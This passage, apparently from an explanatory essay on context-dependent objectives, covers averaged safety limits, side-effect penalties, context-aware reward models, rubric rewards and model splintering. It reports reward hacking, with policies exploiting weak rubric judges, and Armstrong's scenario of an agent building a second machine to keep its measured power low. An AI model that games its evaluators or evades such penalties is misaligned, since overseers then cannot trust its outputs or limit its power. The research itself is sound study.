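A threshold found in one context can be wrong in another. Suppose extra detail helps pharmacists up to level 8 and worried parents up to level 2, and an answer loses value with the square of its distance from the right level. If 90% of the people in the evaluation are pharmacists and 10% are parents, the best single threshold is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4. This is nearly right for pharmacists but far too high for parents, and estimating it more precisely wouldn't change that.

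A system can also meet a limit on an average overall while breaking it in a minority context. In the health example, giving everyone F does harm in 10% of training cases, which meets a 10% limit. On the night line, the same policy does harm in 50% of cases. Emergency callers receive the harmful answer every time in both settings. The table compares several limits, assuming that the assistant maximises the pooled score within each.

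| Limit | Answers given | Harm in training | Harm on the night line | Average value in training | Average value on the night line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% harm overall | F to everyone | 10% | 50% | 7 | −5 |
| At most 5% harm overall | F to half, S to half | 5% | 25% | 6.3 | −0.5 |
| At most 10% harm among emergency callers, context hidden from the assistant | F to 10%, S to 90% | 1% | 5% | 5.7 | 3.1 |
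| No harm among emergency callers, context known to the assistant | F in routine cases, S in emergencies | 0% | 0% | 9.2 | 6 |

The limit on harm among emergency callers still works on the night line because it doesn't depend on how common emergencies are. When the assistant doesn't know the context, the limit lowers average value in training by 1.3 points, since routine callers lose useful instructions too. When the assistant knows the context, the limit removes the harm and lowers average value much less. But the limit only rules out the worst answer, and the assistant still chooses among the others using the same flawed proxy, the pooled score. That score is higher for S than for "seek care now" (R), so emergency callers get an answer worth 2 when R would be worth 10.

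Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the averaging problem "safety compensation". If one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5 and the pair meets the limit, although the second response is unsafe. In one of their experiments, the average cost of a model's responses was below the limit while nearly half were unsafe. Training the model to meet the average limit then did little to make it safer.

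If harm can't be negative, a limit on average harm also limits the share of bad cases, but only loosely. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that a limit of μ on average harm allows a share α of cases to exceed a serious level τ whenever ατ is less than μ. With an average limit of 0.1, almost 10% of cases could have a harm above 1. This matters in practice if those cases all come from the same group of people. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's rate of resisting attacks could differ by up to 42% depending only on which minority group the attack targeted.

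### Limits on shares, prompts and groups

Entesari and Fazlyab limit the share of safety examples on which fine-tuning makes a model worse by more than a set amount. They allowed a share of 5% in their main experiments. This prevents many mild successes from hiding a few severe failures, but a context that makes up less than 5% of the examples could still fail completely. The health example has the same problem, because giving everyone F passes a limit that tolerates harm in 10% of cases.

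Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare a policy's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference policy, and can give more weight to the worst outcomes. They point out that almost no harm may be tolerable in a medical deployment, while more can be accepted in a general assistant. Their method reduced harm further than Safe RLHF did and remained competitive in helpfulness. However, the distribution of costs does not show which users are harmed, so it would stay the same if harmful answers moved from one group of users to another of the same size.

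Peng and colleagues instead apply the limit to every prompt and response. They replace the average cost in the penalty with the average of max(C, 0), so very safe responses cannot offset unsafe ones. The table compares their method, RePO, with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other. The first two result columns use learned reward and cost models, and the last uses GPT-4's judgements on a different set of prompts.

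| Starting model | Method | Responses within the limit | Change in helpfulness score | Responses GPT-4 judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.58% | −0.71 | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | 80.72% | −0.19 | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.08% | +1.01 | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | 76.74% | −1.20 | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SACPO | 53.73% | +2.90 | 24.95% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | 91.46% | +0.16 | 68.60% |

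RePO was safer than both alternatives and more helpful than Safe RLHF, so the stricter limit did not visibly reduce helpfulness in that comparison. SACPO gained more helpfulness on the Llama model, but nearly half its responses exceeded the limit. These are small models, and GPT-4 still rated more than a quarter of RePO's responses unsafe.

A limit on each prompt also can't separate contexts that produce the same prompt. Suppose Dai and colleagues' cost model learned only from safety labels, and annotators marked F as harmful in 10% of cases. The fitted cost would be log(0.1/0.9), or −2.2, which counts as safe. If the developers retrained the model on night-line data, where F is harmful half the time, the cost would rise to 0 and F would still pass. A safety margin would exclude F, but someone would have to know it was needed.

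### A side-effect measure that stops working

Constraints on side effects raise a different problem, since designers can't list every kind of damage in advance. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) proposed a general measure that avoids the list. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which can even be random, and penalises the system for changing how well it could achieve them. For an action a and a baseline action a₀, usually doing nothing, the penalty is proportional to

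Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(a₀)|,

where Qᵢ is the best value the system could still obtain for auxiliary goal i after taking the action. If doing nothing leaves two goals attainable at values of 10 and 10, and an action changes these to 12 and 7, the sum is 5. Breaking a vase tends to change what the system can achieve later, and so does acquiring a great deal of power.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alexander Turner's thesis, reports that the method avoided side effects in simple environments without anyone specifying what counted as a side effect. The measure is still used. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes it as a way to encourage cautious, reversible behaviour, and explains that penalising gains as well as losses helps remove incentives to manipulate or preserve particular abilities.

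Stuart Armstrong accepts that this penalty tracks power and side effects in typical situations, but argues that it stops doing so in more general ones. He treats this as a case of model splintering, in which features that went together in familiar situations no longer do so in new ones. The penalty depends on what the agent itself can achieve, so if the agent can build a second machine, that machine could pursue the main goal while keeping the first agent's abilities at their baseline level. The penalty would stay low even though the two machines together had become much more powerful. Tests in a small grid world where the agent cannot build another agent would not reveal this problem.

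Turner responds by measuring the agent's ability to achieve its own main goal, so the agent can't get better at achieving that goal without raising the measure. This closes the gap between auxiliary goals and the main one. It is less clear whether the measure covers power held by a second machine, since the first agent's ability may not reflect that power.

Armstrong also objects that whether emptying a bucket of water matters may depend on whether someone has a sentimental attachment to the water, and a measure that ignores people's values can't distinguish the two cases. Adding those values to the auxiliary goals would help, but the designer would then need much of the information the measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

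### Limits that hold in most contexts

The best reply to these failures is that some limits are right in nearly every context, even if the best answer varies. The health example suggests that this is more plausible when the harm is severe, because it then matters less how common each context is. Banning F is worthwhile only if emergencies make up more than 15% of cases, the point at which S overtakes F. If F were worth −200 in an emergency, that threshold would fall to about 2%.

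Limits on helping with mass-casualty weapons and on disabling the means of stopping or monitoring a system seem likely to suit a very wide range of contexts. A requirement to take an easy precaution can also suit many contexts. For example, a rule that every answer about medicines must list the symptoms that need urgent care would delay a routine caller by a few seconds and could save an emergency caller's life.

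Privacy limits are much harder to state without mentioning the context than numeric limits are, since a patient's doctor may need a record that the patient's employer should never see. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested seven models as agents in simulated economic settings and found that limits requiring judgement about information or protected attributes tended to remain difficult across models. GLM-5 broke explicit rules in 2.7% of cases but privacy limits in 41.7%. Numeric limits were easier for some models, although o3-mini broke explicit rules 28.7% of the time. A numeric limit that is easy to check can still be wrong for the context. For example, a spending cap that suits an agent buying stationery would stop another agent from paying a hospital's suppliers.

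Models often change their safety judgements when a prompt is reworded, even where the judgement should stay the same. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) grouped variants of the same prompt and counted a group as correct only if the model handled every variant correctly. On unfamiliar safety prompts, GPT-5.2 got 26.47% of groups right. In one set of experiments on other models, training for consistency raised the average across safety, moral and mathematical questions from 23.05% to 56.54%. But training too strongly for consistency could make a model ignore differences between prompts that should change its answer, and lower its overall accuracy.

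## Giving the objective its context as an input

A model trained to ignore rewording must still change its answer when a difference between two prompts calls for it. Developers can make the objective account for such differences by scoring each action together with its context. In the health example, full dosing instructions (F) would then score 10 in a routine case and −20 in an emergency, instead of 7 in both.

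The fixed-target remedies can limit the damage from a missing context, but an assistant must be able to tell the callers apart to give F to one and "seek care now" (R) to the other.

### Contextual decision processes

In a contextual decision process, a system observes a context c, chooses an action a and receives a reward r(a, c) that depends on both. The process can have many steps, each with its own context. Researchers usually call the one-step version a contextual bandit. A policy π assigns an action to each context, and the aim is to maximise E[r(π(c), c)], the average reward over the contexts that occur. The best policy that observes the context earns

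E[maxₐ r(a, c)],

while the best policy that gives the same answer everywhere earns

maxₐ E[r(a, c)].

The expected value of the best policy that observes the context is at least as high as that of the best single answer, because the policy could give that answer in every context. The difference is the most that knowing the context can add. In the health example it is 3 points both in the training mix and on the night line, since the best single answer is worth 7 in each. It is largest, at 4.8 points, when emergencies make up 20% of cases.

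The best action in each context also stays the same when some contexts become more common. The hospital could therefore move its assistant from a daytime line to the night line without retraining it. This assumes that r(a, c) is accurate in both contexts and that the assistant recognises which one it is in. But a language model receives only a prompt, perhaps with a user profile or a note from the developer, and has to infer the rest of the context.

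### Choosing a context and judging within it

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, divide a reward model's work into two steps, first settling which context applies and then judging the answers in that context. They borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement basic if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances. They argue that many, perhaps most, of the comparisons annotators make are non-basic. For instance, the better reply to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. Annotators who aren't told this have to guess, and the reward model learns their guesses along with their preferences.

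In their model, a user has an intent i, and u(i, y) is the utility of answer y for that intent. The prompt x only partly reveals the intent, so each prompt leaves a probability distribution over possible contexts z. Let D be the true difference in utility between two answers, averaged over the contexts the prompt leaves open, and let D_z be the difference within context z. A hat marks the reward model's estimate. Then

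|D − D̂| ≤ Σ p(z|x) |D_z − D̂_z| + Σ |D̂_z| |p(z|x) − p̂(z|x)|,

where both sums run over contexts. The first sum is the error in judging answers within each context. The second is the error in estimating how likely each context is, and it counts for more where the choice of answer matters more.

In the health example, F beats R by 6 points in a routine case and loses by 30 in an emergency. Suppose a reward model has both differences exactly right but uses a 10% probability that a night-line caller is in an emergency, when the true figure is 50%. It estimates the average difference as 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 30 = 2.4 in favour of F. The true difference is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 30 = −12. Because the model is right about each case, the whole error, 0.4 × 6 + 0.4 × 30 = 14.4 points, comes from the wrong probability of an emergency.

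Pitis and colleagues note that developers can shift difficulty between inferring the context and judging answers given that context. With no context, the reward model has nothing to infer, and all the difficulty is in the judging. If the context were detailed enough to specify the best answer, judging would be trivial, but inferring the context would be as hard as writing the answer. They expect a useful middle ground in which one short description of the context is enough to decide many comparisons.

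To test whether models can judge within a context, they built datasets in which the context alone decides the preference. GPT-4 Turbo wrote pairs of answers to a prompt and two contexts that favor opposite answers. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student in a nutrition class should get the essay with nutritional facts, and a student entering a business competition should get the one about profits. Each context was either a short criterion or a longer scenario. People who checked 100 examples of each kind agreed with the labels 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

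The table shows how often several models chose the right answer. The last column gives results on Multifaceted Bench, a separate dataset in which a system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer) supplies the context.

| Model | No context | Criterion given | Scenario given | Multifaceted Bench, context given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B) | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
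| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| The same Mistral model after context training | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |

Without the context, every model scored close to chance, as intended. The context-trained model learned from examples of the same kind as those in the two middle columns, so its scores there overstate its ability. Its gain of almost 11 points on Multifaceted Bench is the fairer measure and is still large for a 7-billion-parameter model. All the models did worse with scenarios than with criteria, presumably because they have to infer from a scenario what matters.

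Models can also ignore a context completely. Pitis and colleagues took ordinary comparisons and added a request for bad examples, with an instruction to rate poor responses higher. A model that followed the instruction would mostly reverse the original human preferences. On one dataset, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct still agreed with those preferences 69.8% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo did so 39.3% of the time. These models are from 2024, but Zhou and Li's 2026 test of reward models showed that the weakness remains.

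Inferring the context was harder than using it. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of real users' preferences, the context-trained model agreed with people 77.2% of the time without a context. Agreement rose only to 78.1% when GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two answers, but reached 90.9% when GPT-4 wrote the context after seeing which answer the person had chosen. The last figure is an upper limit, because a context written that way can reveal the choice.

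Past choices by the same person help more. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles, had GPT-4 Turbo choose answers as each user would, and then tried to reconstruct the profiles from samples of those choices. Average agreement was 52.8% with no profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32, and 80.3% with the true profile. Real people are probably less consistent than GPT-4 Turbo simulating a user.

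Making the context explicit also lets developers choose how to combine the contexts, for example by expected utility if they know the stakes, instead of getting the Borda count by default.

### Rubrics for each prompt

A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring an answer. If every prompt has its own rubric, the objective changes with the prompt, and the developer can read what it asks for. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained language models this way on medical and scientific questions. Each criterion j has a weight w_j, and a judge model decides whether the answer meets it (c_j = 1) or not (c_j = 0). The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

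r(x, y) = Σ w_j c_j(x, y) / Σ w_j.

One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The essential criteria are the correct formula and a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents. A less important criterion is an explanation of why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. A general instruction to be accurate and clear would not specify any of these criteria for a judge.

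Gunjal and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, write the rubrics from reference answers. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score instead of adding up the weights. This version improved on a judge without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics, which supports letting the objective vary.

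A further comparison on 1,000 HealthBench conversations separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

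A rubric that a model wrote unaided worked about as well as a reference answer without a rubric. The best results needed both a rubric and a reference answer, or a rubric written by a human. So a good part of the benefit comes from knowing what a good answer to the prompt contains. The main HealthBench results also used the same judge, GPT-4o-mini, for training and evaluation, so some of the gain may reflect answers that this judge tends to score highly. This objection applies less to the smaller gain on the multiple-choice test.

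Reward models can also write their own criteria. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek's version. The reward model reads a query and the candidate answers, writes principles for judging them, writes a critique based on those principles, and gives each answer a score from 1 to 10. In training, it receives a reward of 1 when its highest score goes to the answer known to be best, and −1 otherwise. Nobody grades the principles directly, but training reinforces them when they lead to correct verdicts.

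The 27-billion-parameter version averaged 69.9 across four tests of reward models, compared with 67.5 without the principles. Sampling 32 sets of principles and combining the verdicts raised the average to 71.0, and using a second model to filter out poor critiques raised it to 72.8. GPT-4o averaged 71.3. The improvement was uneven, though. On the test of factual correctness, the DeepSeek model scored 59.8 before the extra sampling, while a conventional reward model trained on the same base scored 66.7.

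The training mattered because untrained models didn't reliably choose good principles. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o scored 76.1 without principles and 75.9 with its own. When Liu and colleagues kept only the principles that had led to correct verdicts, it scored 77.8. Gemma-2-27B, a weaker model, improved from 59.1 to 64.0 with its own principles and to 68.0 with the filtered ones. On an instruction-following test, Gemma's own principles made no real difference.

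Neither method adds information about the user. If a pharmacist and a worried parent type the same question, they get the same rubric or a random variation of it. A careful rubric could require the answer to cover both readers, or to ask which one is writing, but it can't set one standard for answering the pharmacist and another for answering the parent.

### Written principles applied case by case

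Developers of large commercial models also publish long documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), the Spec covers conflicting instructions, risky situations and sensitive topics, and sets defaults for matters such as honesty and style. A default suits a varying objective because it holds only until something in the context overrides it. Guo and Wolfe call the Spec "a living document" that changes as OpenAI finds "new cases that require specification".

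In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, written mostly by Askell and Carlsmith. It contrasts clear rules with good judgement and values "that can be applied contextually". It describes advantages of rules, such as being more transparent in advance, but also lists models' limited knowledge of "the context in which they're being deployed" among the main reasons they cause harm. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models should be able to apply broad principles in new situations instead of following specific rules mechanically.

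Anthropic relies on Claude's judgement but also gives it specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity. Anthropic explains that these guidelines often contain knowledge or context that Claude lacks by default. Claude should give them priority over more general forms of helpfulness, but they should never conflict with the constitution as a whole. This arrangement is sensible because someone who has seen many medical conversations can describe a recurring context once, and the general principles still apply to cases that the guidelines do not mention.

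Principles in ordinary language can apply in contexts that no list of rubrics covers. Two principles for the health assistant might be to give people the information they need to manage their own treatment and to protect them from serious harm. The first favours F in a routine case, and the second favours R in an emergency. However, nobody can check in advance how a model will weigh these principles. If another model scores answers against the document during training, its score is also a proxy. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward from an AI judge inherits the judge's biases and blind spots, and that the system in training can learn to exploit them.

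In the moral graph, proposed by Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, each point is a value, and each link records that people consider one value wiser than another in a particular context. For example, people might consider respecting a caller's independence wiser than urging caution when the question is routine, but consider urging caution wiser when the caller has chest pain. These two links don't contradict each other because each applies only in its own context. A model that uses the graph still has to recognise the context. The graph doesn't help where people disagree about which value is wiser, and it doesn't include contexts that nobody has asked people about.

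### How systems over-optimise rubrics

A prompt-specific rubric removes the error from averaging over prompts, but it is still a proxy for a good answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how badly such rubrics fail under optimisation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. For comparison, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

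At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to count as met were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. In medicine, the share grew in the same way when the weak judge trained larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

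The judges made three kinds of mistake in roughly equal numbers. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, credited something the answer had merely implied, or treated a related topic as the specific claim the rubric required. The strong judge made about one-seventh as many mistakes, in almost the same proportions.

Better judging did not solve the whole problem. With the rubrics, the panel of three models preferred the answers of the medical model trained with the strong judge to those of the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

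Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a plausible reason. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics went to things an answer should include, and less than 9% to checking facts or avoiding faults. It is much easier for rubric writers to list the facts a good answer contains than all the ways an answer could become misleading or bloated. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell slightly. Answers became longer and contained more false claims. The size of the effect is uncertain because the evidence is correlational, each configuration had only one training run, and the final verdicts came from models.

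*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a related problem with weighted sums, where an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. Suppose the rubric for an emergency gives 5 points for telling the caller to seek care and 1 point for each of six details about the medicine. An answer that gives all six details but doesn't tell the caller to seek care gets 6 of 11 points, while an answer that only tells the caller to seek care gets 5. The paper discusses grouping criteria so that an answer scores only if it meets every one in the group. If the details were grouped with the instruction to seek care, an answer with only the details would earn nothing.

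Criteria that suit a profession can fail in the same way. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal terms and length. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the answers grew so long that they hit the length limit before reaching a conclusion. This is an extreme case because the reward was a fixed score with no check on correctness. But lawyers cite cases and use legal terms, so a developer who wanted a standard fit for law might well have chosen those features.

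Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a way to decide when to stop training. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer compares the probabilities the model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. As training succeeds, the two probabilities move closer together. In every run, they were closest within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's rubric score. A developer could therefore stop near the peak without paying for a panel. But the signal tracks a score based on the rubric, so a developer can't use it to detect that the rubric omits something important.

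### Revising rubrics during training

A fixed rubric becomes easier to exploit as the model learns which answers satisfy it, so several researchers have tried changing the rubric during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of the criteria at each step, so the model is rarely scored on the same set twice. This should discourage the model from relying on a few easy criteria, but it can't add one that the rubric's author forgot. The paper also describes a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the model's sampled answers differ. If every sampled answer omits the warning to seek care, a rule based only on disagreement would give that criterion no weight.

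*MetaRubric* (2026) goes further by using the model's own answers to adapt the rubric during training. It also checks whether the judge has evidence for each point it awards, by deleting the passage that supposedly earned the point and judging the answer again. Sometimes the judge still awards the point. Such errors can distort training under group relative policy optimisation, a common method that compares each answer with the average of several answers to the same prompt. Suppose four answers deserve 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. If the judge wrongly adds 0.3 to the first, it scores 0.7 against an average of 0.575, and training makes the worst answer more likely.

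A good argument for revising a rubric in response to actual answers is that mistakes are easier to see during training than to predict beforehand. Gunjal and colleagues got the same score, 37.2%, with and without criteria for common pitfalls. They suggest that a model writing a rubric in advance can't easily foresee the mistakes another model will make.

Revision is less certain to close the gap that remains under a strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest online revision as a next step but did not test it. Wang and colleagues warn that when a system and its evaluator adapt to each other, they often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. If the model that revises the rubric is as biased toward long answers as the judge, more rounds of revision won't make the answers shorter. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubrics before training starts, and presents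 this as a complement to changes during training. Repairs made in advance are easier for people to inspect, but they face the problem of foresight that Gunjal and colleagues describe.

All of this concerns the gap between a rubric and a good answer to the same prompt. A developer who perfected every rubric would solve the ordinary Goodhart problem for each prompt, but the assistant would still need to know which kind of caller had sent the prompt.

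### The cost in data

If each context has a separate objective, each objective needs its own evidence. If an assistant's context consisted of 20 yes-or-no facts about the caller, there would be more than a million possible combinations, and 10,000 ratings would leave almost all of them with no ratings.

A developer needs less data where the context matters most. If the developer estimates an answer's value in emergencies from the pooled average over all contexts, the estimate is wrong by d, however many ratings went into it. An estimate from n emergency ratings alone has a typical error of σ/√n, where σ is the spread of individual ratings around the emergency value, so it is more accurate once n exceeds σ²/d². Suppose σ is 10. F is worth −20 in an emergency and 7 in the pooled data, so d is 27 and a single rating is enough. For R, d is 5.4 and the separate estimate needs four ratings. For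 the short answer (S), d is 3.6 and it needs eight. Where contexts barely differ, the separate estimate needs many more ratings, but the pooled average has little error.

The calculation assumes that the developer has some ratings from the context, labelled with that context. If a kind of emergency occurs once in 10,000 questions, 10,000 ratings will contain about one example of it, and quite possibly none. Reward models reduce this problem by giving similar descriptions similar treatment, so a rating for chest pain also affects the score for breathlessness. This reduces the number of ratings needed if similar descriptions call for similar answers, but it can fail in contexts that nobody foresaw.

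Writing a rubric for each prompt takes a lot of work. The medical dataset of Gunjal and colleagues has about 20,000 questions and more than 150,000 criteria, so they had models write the criteria. Clinicians wrote some 48,000 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. Pitis and colleagues propose asking annotators to describe the context of an ambiguous prompt instead of only ranking the answers. They expect there to be fewer relevant contexts than possible answers, so each description could settle many comparisons. Their results with user profiles give this some support, although the users were simulated.

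### Misreading the context

An assistant that acts on the context can act on the wrong one. Let p be the share of callers in an emergency and q the share of those emergencies that the assistant mistakes for routine cases. Assume for now that it reads every routine case correctly. Routine callers get F, worth 10. Emergency callers get R, worth 10, if the assistant reads them correctly and F, worth −20, if it doesn't. The average value is

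(1 − p) × 10 + p × [(1 − q) × 10 − q × 20] = 10 − 30pq.

On the night line, where p is one half, this is 10 − 15q. Always giving R is worth 7 there, so reading the context is better only if q is below 0.2. The table gives the limit on q for other mixes.

| Share of emergencies | Best single answer | Its average value | Reading the context is better if it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | F | 7 | less than 100% of emergencies |
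| 20% | S or R | 5.2 | less than 80% |
| 30% | R | 5.8 | less than 47% |
| 50% | R | 7 | less than 20% |
| 80% | R | 8.8 | less than 5% |

In the training mix, even a very poor reader is an improvement, because the alternative gives F to every emergency caller. When emergencies are common, the safe answer is right for most callers, so the assistant has to be accurate to beat it. A developer who measured a 30% miss rate in training could reasonably conclude that the system works well, then find that it did worse on the night line than a recorded message telling everyone to seek care. The miss rate may also change, since frightened callers at night may describe their symptoms differently.

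The limit on missed emergencies is tighter when the stakes are higher. If F were worth −200 in an emergency, the average value would be 10 − 210pq. Reading the context would be worthwhile only if the assistant missed fewer than about 3% of emergencies on the night line and fewer than 21% in the training mix.

Mistaking a routine case for an emergency loses fewer points per caller than missing an emergency. Giving a routine caller R instead of F loses 6 points, so if the assistant misreads a share s of routine cases, the average falls by a further 6(1 − p)s. This can still exceed the loss from missed emergencies. With the training mix and F back at −20, missing 10% of emergencies lowers the average by 0.3 points, while misreading 10% of routine cases lowers it by 0.54, because routine cases are nine times as common.

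An assistant can limit the damage by acting on the probability of each context instead of on its best guess. The thresholds for the mix of callers also apply to a single caller, so S is the best answer when the chance of an emergency is between about 15% and 20%. Suppose the assistant misses 20% of emergencies on the night line. Of every 60 callers it classifies as routine, 10 are in an emergency, a chance of about 17%. Giving those 60 callers S instead of F raises the average value from 7 to 7.2. The assistant then does slightly better than the recorded message instead of tying with it, and no caller in an emergency gets F.

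The assistant could also ask the caller. At a 20% miss rate, the night line loses 3 points on average from misreading, so a question that halved the rate would gain 1.5 points. It would be worth asking if the average caller's loss in time and patience were smaller than that. But the reply is only as good as the caller's honesty and self-knowledge. A parent who has learned that pharmacists get fuller answers can claim to be one, and someone having a heart attack may sincerely say it is indigestion. The calculation also assumes that p depends only on the callers, which would no longer be true if the system could influence them.

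## Extending and revising the objective in new contexts

An assistant that misreads a caller's context could have given the right answer, but in some contexts nobody has settled what the right answer is. Suppose the hospital starts taking calls from people who feel well but whose wristbands have detected a dangerous heart rhythm. No annotator has judged such a call, and the developers have no rubric that settles whether it counts as an emergency. Either the system has to extend the objective to the new context itself, or people have to watch what happens and revise the proxy.

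### How a concept comes apart

Stuart Armstrong's main example of model splintering is happiness. Happy people tend to smile, to say in surveys that they are happy, and to have certain chemicals in their brains. So far, they have all been living beings with a continuous identity. The word is useful because these features usually occur together, but they don't have to. Someone with frozen facial muscles can be happy without smiling, and a short program can print "I am happy" forever, presumably without feeling anything. People with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories, may feel happy but lack some of the usual continuity. Armstrong is inclined to call what they feel happiness and to give the program's output a different name, but he treats both as judgement calls.

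The exact definition of happiness matters much more when happiness is a system's objective than when it is only a description. A system whose definition excluded people with amnesia could sacrifice their happiness to any other goal. Armstrong calls this problem reward splintering. It happens when a reward depends on a concept whose features no longer occur together, so that several versions of the reward fit the old data but give different values in new cases.

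A system can learn about a new feature without its reward splintering. Armstrong imagines a system that talks to people and is rewarded based on whether they then click a button to show they were happy with the conversation. If the system learns to recognise people who arrive in a good mood, it can predict clicks better, but the reward hasn't changed. If it then learns to recognise smiles and finds that they almost always accompany a happy click, the reward could depend on either the smile or the click, though this makes no practical difference yet. The reward splinters when the system meets people who smile and leave without clicking, or bored people who click at random.

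A new context can also bring two objectives into conflict for the first time. Armstrong describes a system that acts as both a social worker and a police officer. Some of its training cases reward it for making people happy and others for enforcing the law, but no case involves both. When enforcing the law would make someone unhappy, the training data don't show how to make the trade-off. The system might find a broader objective that explains both kinds of case, such as its programmers' approval, but that would be a guess about what the cases had in common.

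### Detecting a split

Armstrong uses the term "concept extrapolation" for extending a concept across such a split. The system has to detect the split and generate candidate extensions. While the candidates disagree, it acts conservatively and asks people for advice.

To detect a split, the system considers many possible reward functions r and compares each with the rewards R in its training data. Each candidate receives a weight

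f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r)),

where d measures how far the candidate departs from the training rewards and c measures how complicated it is. Let m(r) be the highest expected value of r that the system could achieve by pursuing r alone. Armstrong's measure of splintering is then

Σ f(r) m(r) − m(Σ f(r) r).

The first term adds up what the system could achieve under each candidate if it pursued that candidate alone. The second term is what it could achieve by pursuing the weighted mix with a single policy. The difference is zero if one policy is best for every candidate, and it grows as the candidates become harder to satisfy together.

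The callers with wristbands illustrate this. One candidate treats a call as an emergency only if the caller feels ill, and another whenever the caller has a dangerous heart rhythm. Suppose the two always agreed in training and each has a weight of one half. For a caller who feels well but has a dangerous rhythm, the first candidate gives each answer its routine value and the second gives it its emergency value. The best answer is full dosing instructions (F) under the first candidate alone and "seek care now" (R) under the second alone, and each is worth 10. Under the mix, the best answer is R, worth 7 as on the night line, so the measure is 10 − 7 = 3. For an ordinary routine caller, F is best under both candidates and the measure is zero.

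Those 3 points are also the average gain from learning which candidate is right before answering, so the measure estimates the value of asking someone.

The wrong candidate can still get the larger weight. If both candidates fit the training data perfectly but "feels ill" is simpler by two units, its weight is 7.4 times as large. F then becomes the best answer under the mix, with a value of 6.4. The measure rises to 3.6, so the system would still detect the split. But if it then maximised the mix, it would give dosing instructions to someone with a dangerous heart rhythm only because one definition was shorter.

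Armstrong adds that the system should compare each new situation with its original training data, not with its latest extension of that data. Suppose a system that can see only colour learns to count red objects in a place where every red object is a cube. It then moves to a place with objects of every shape and keeps counting the red ones. If it later learns to see shapes, its recent behaviour suggests that the objective was always to count red objects. But the original data fit "count cubes" equally well, and the system can discover this only by going back to that data.

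### Finding the right candidates

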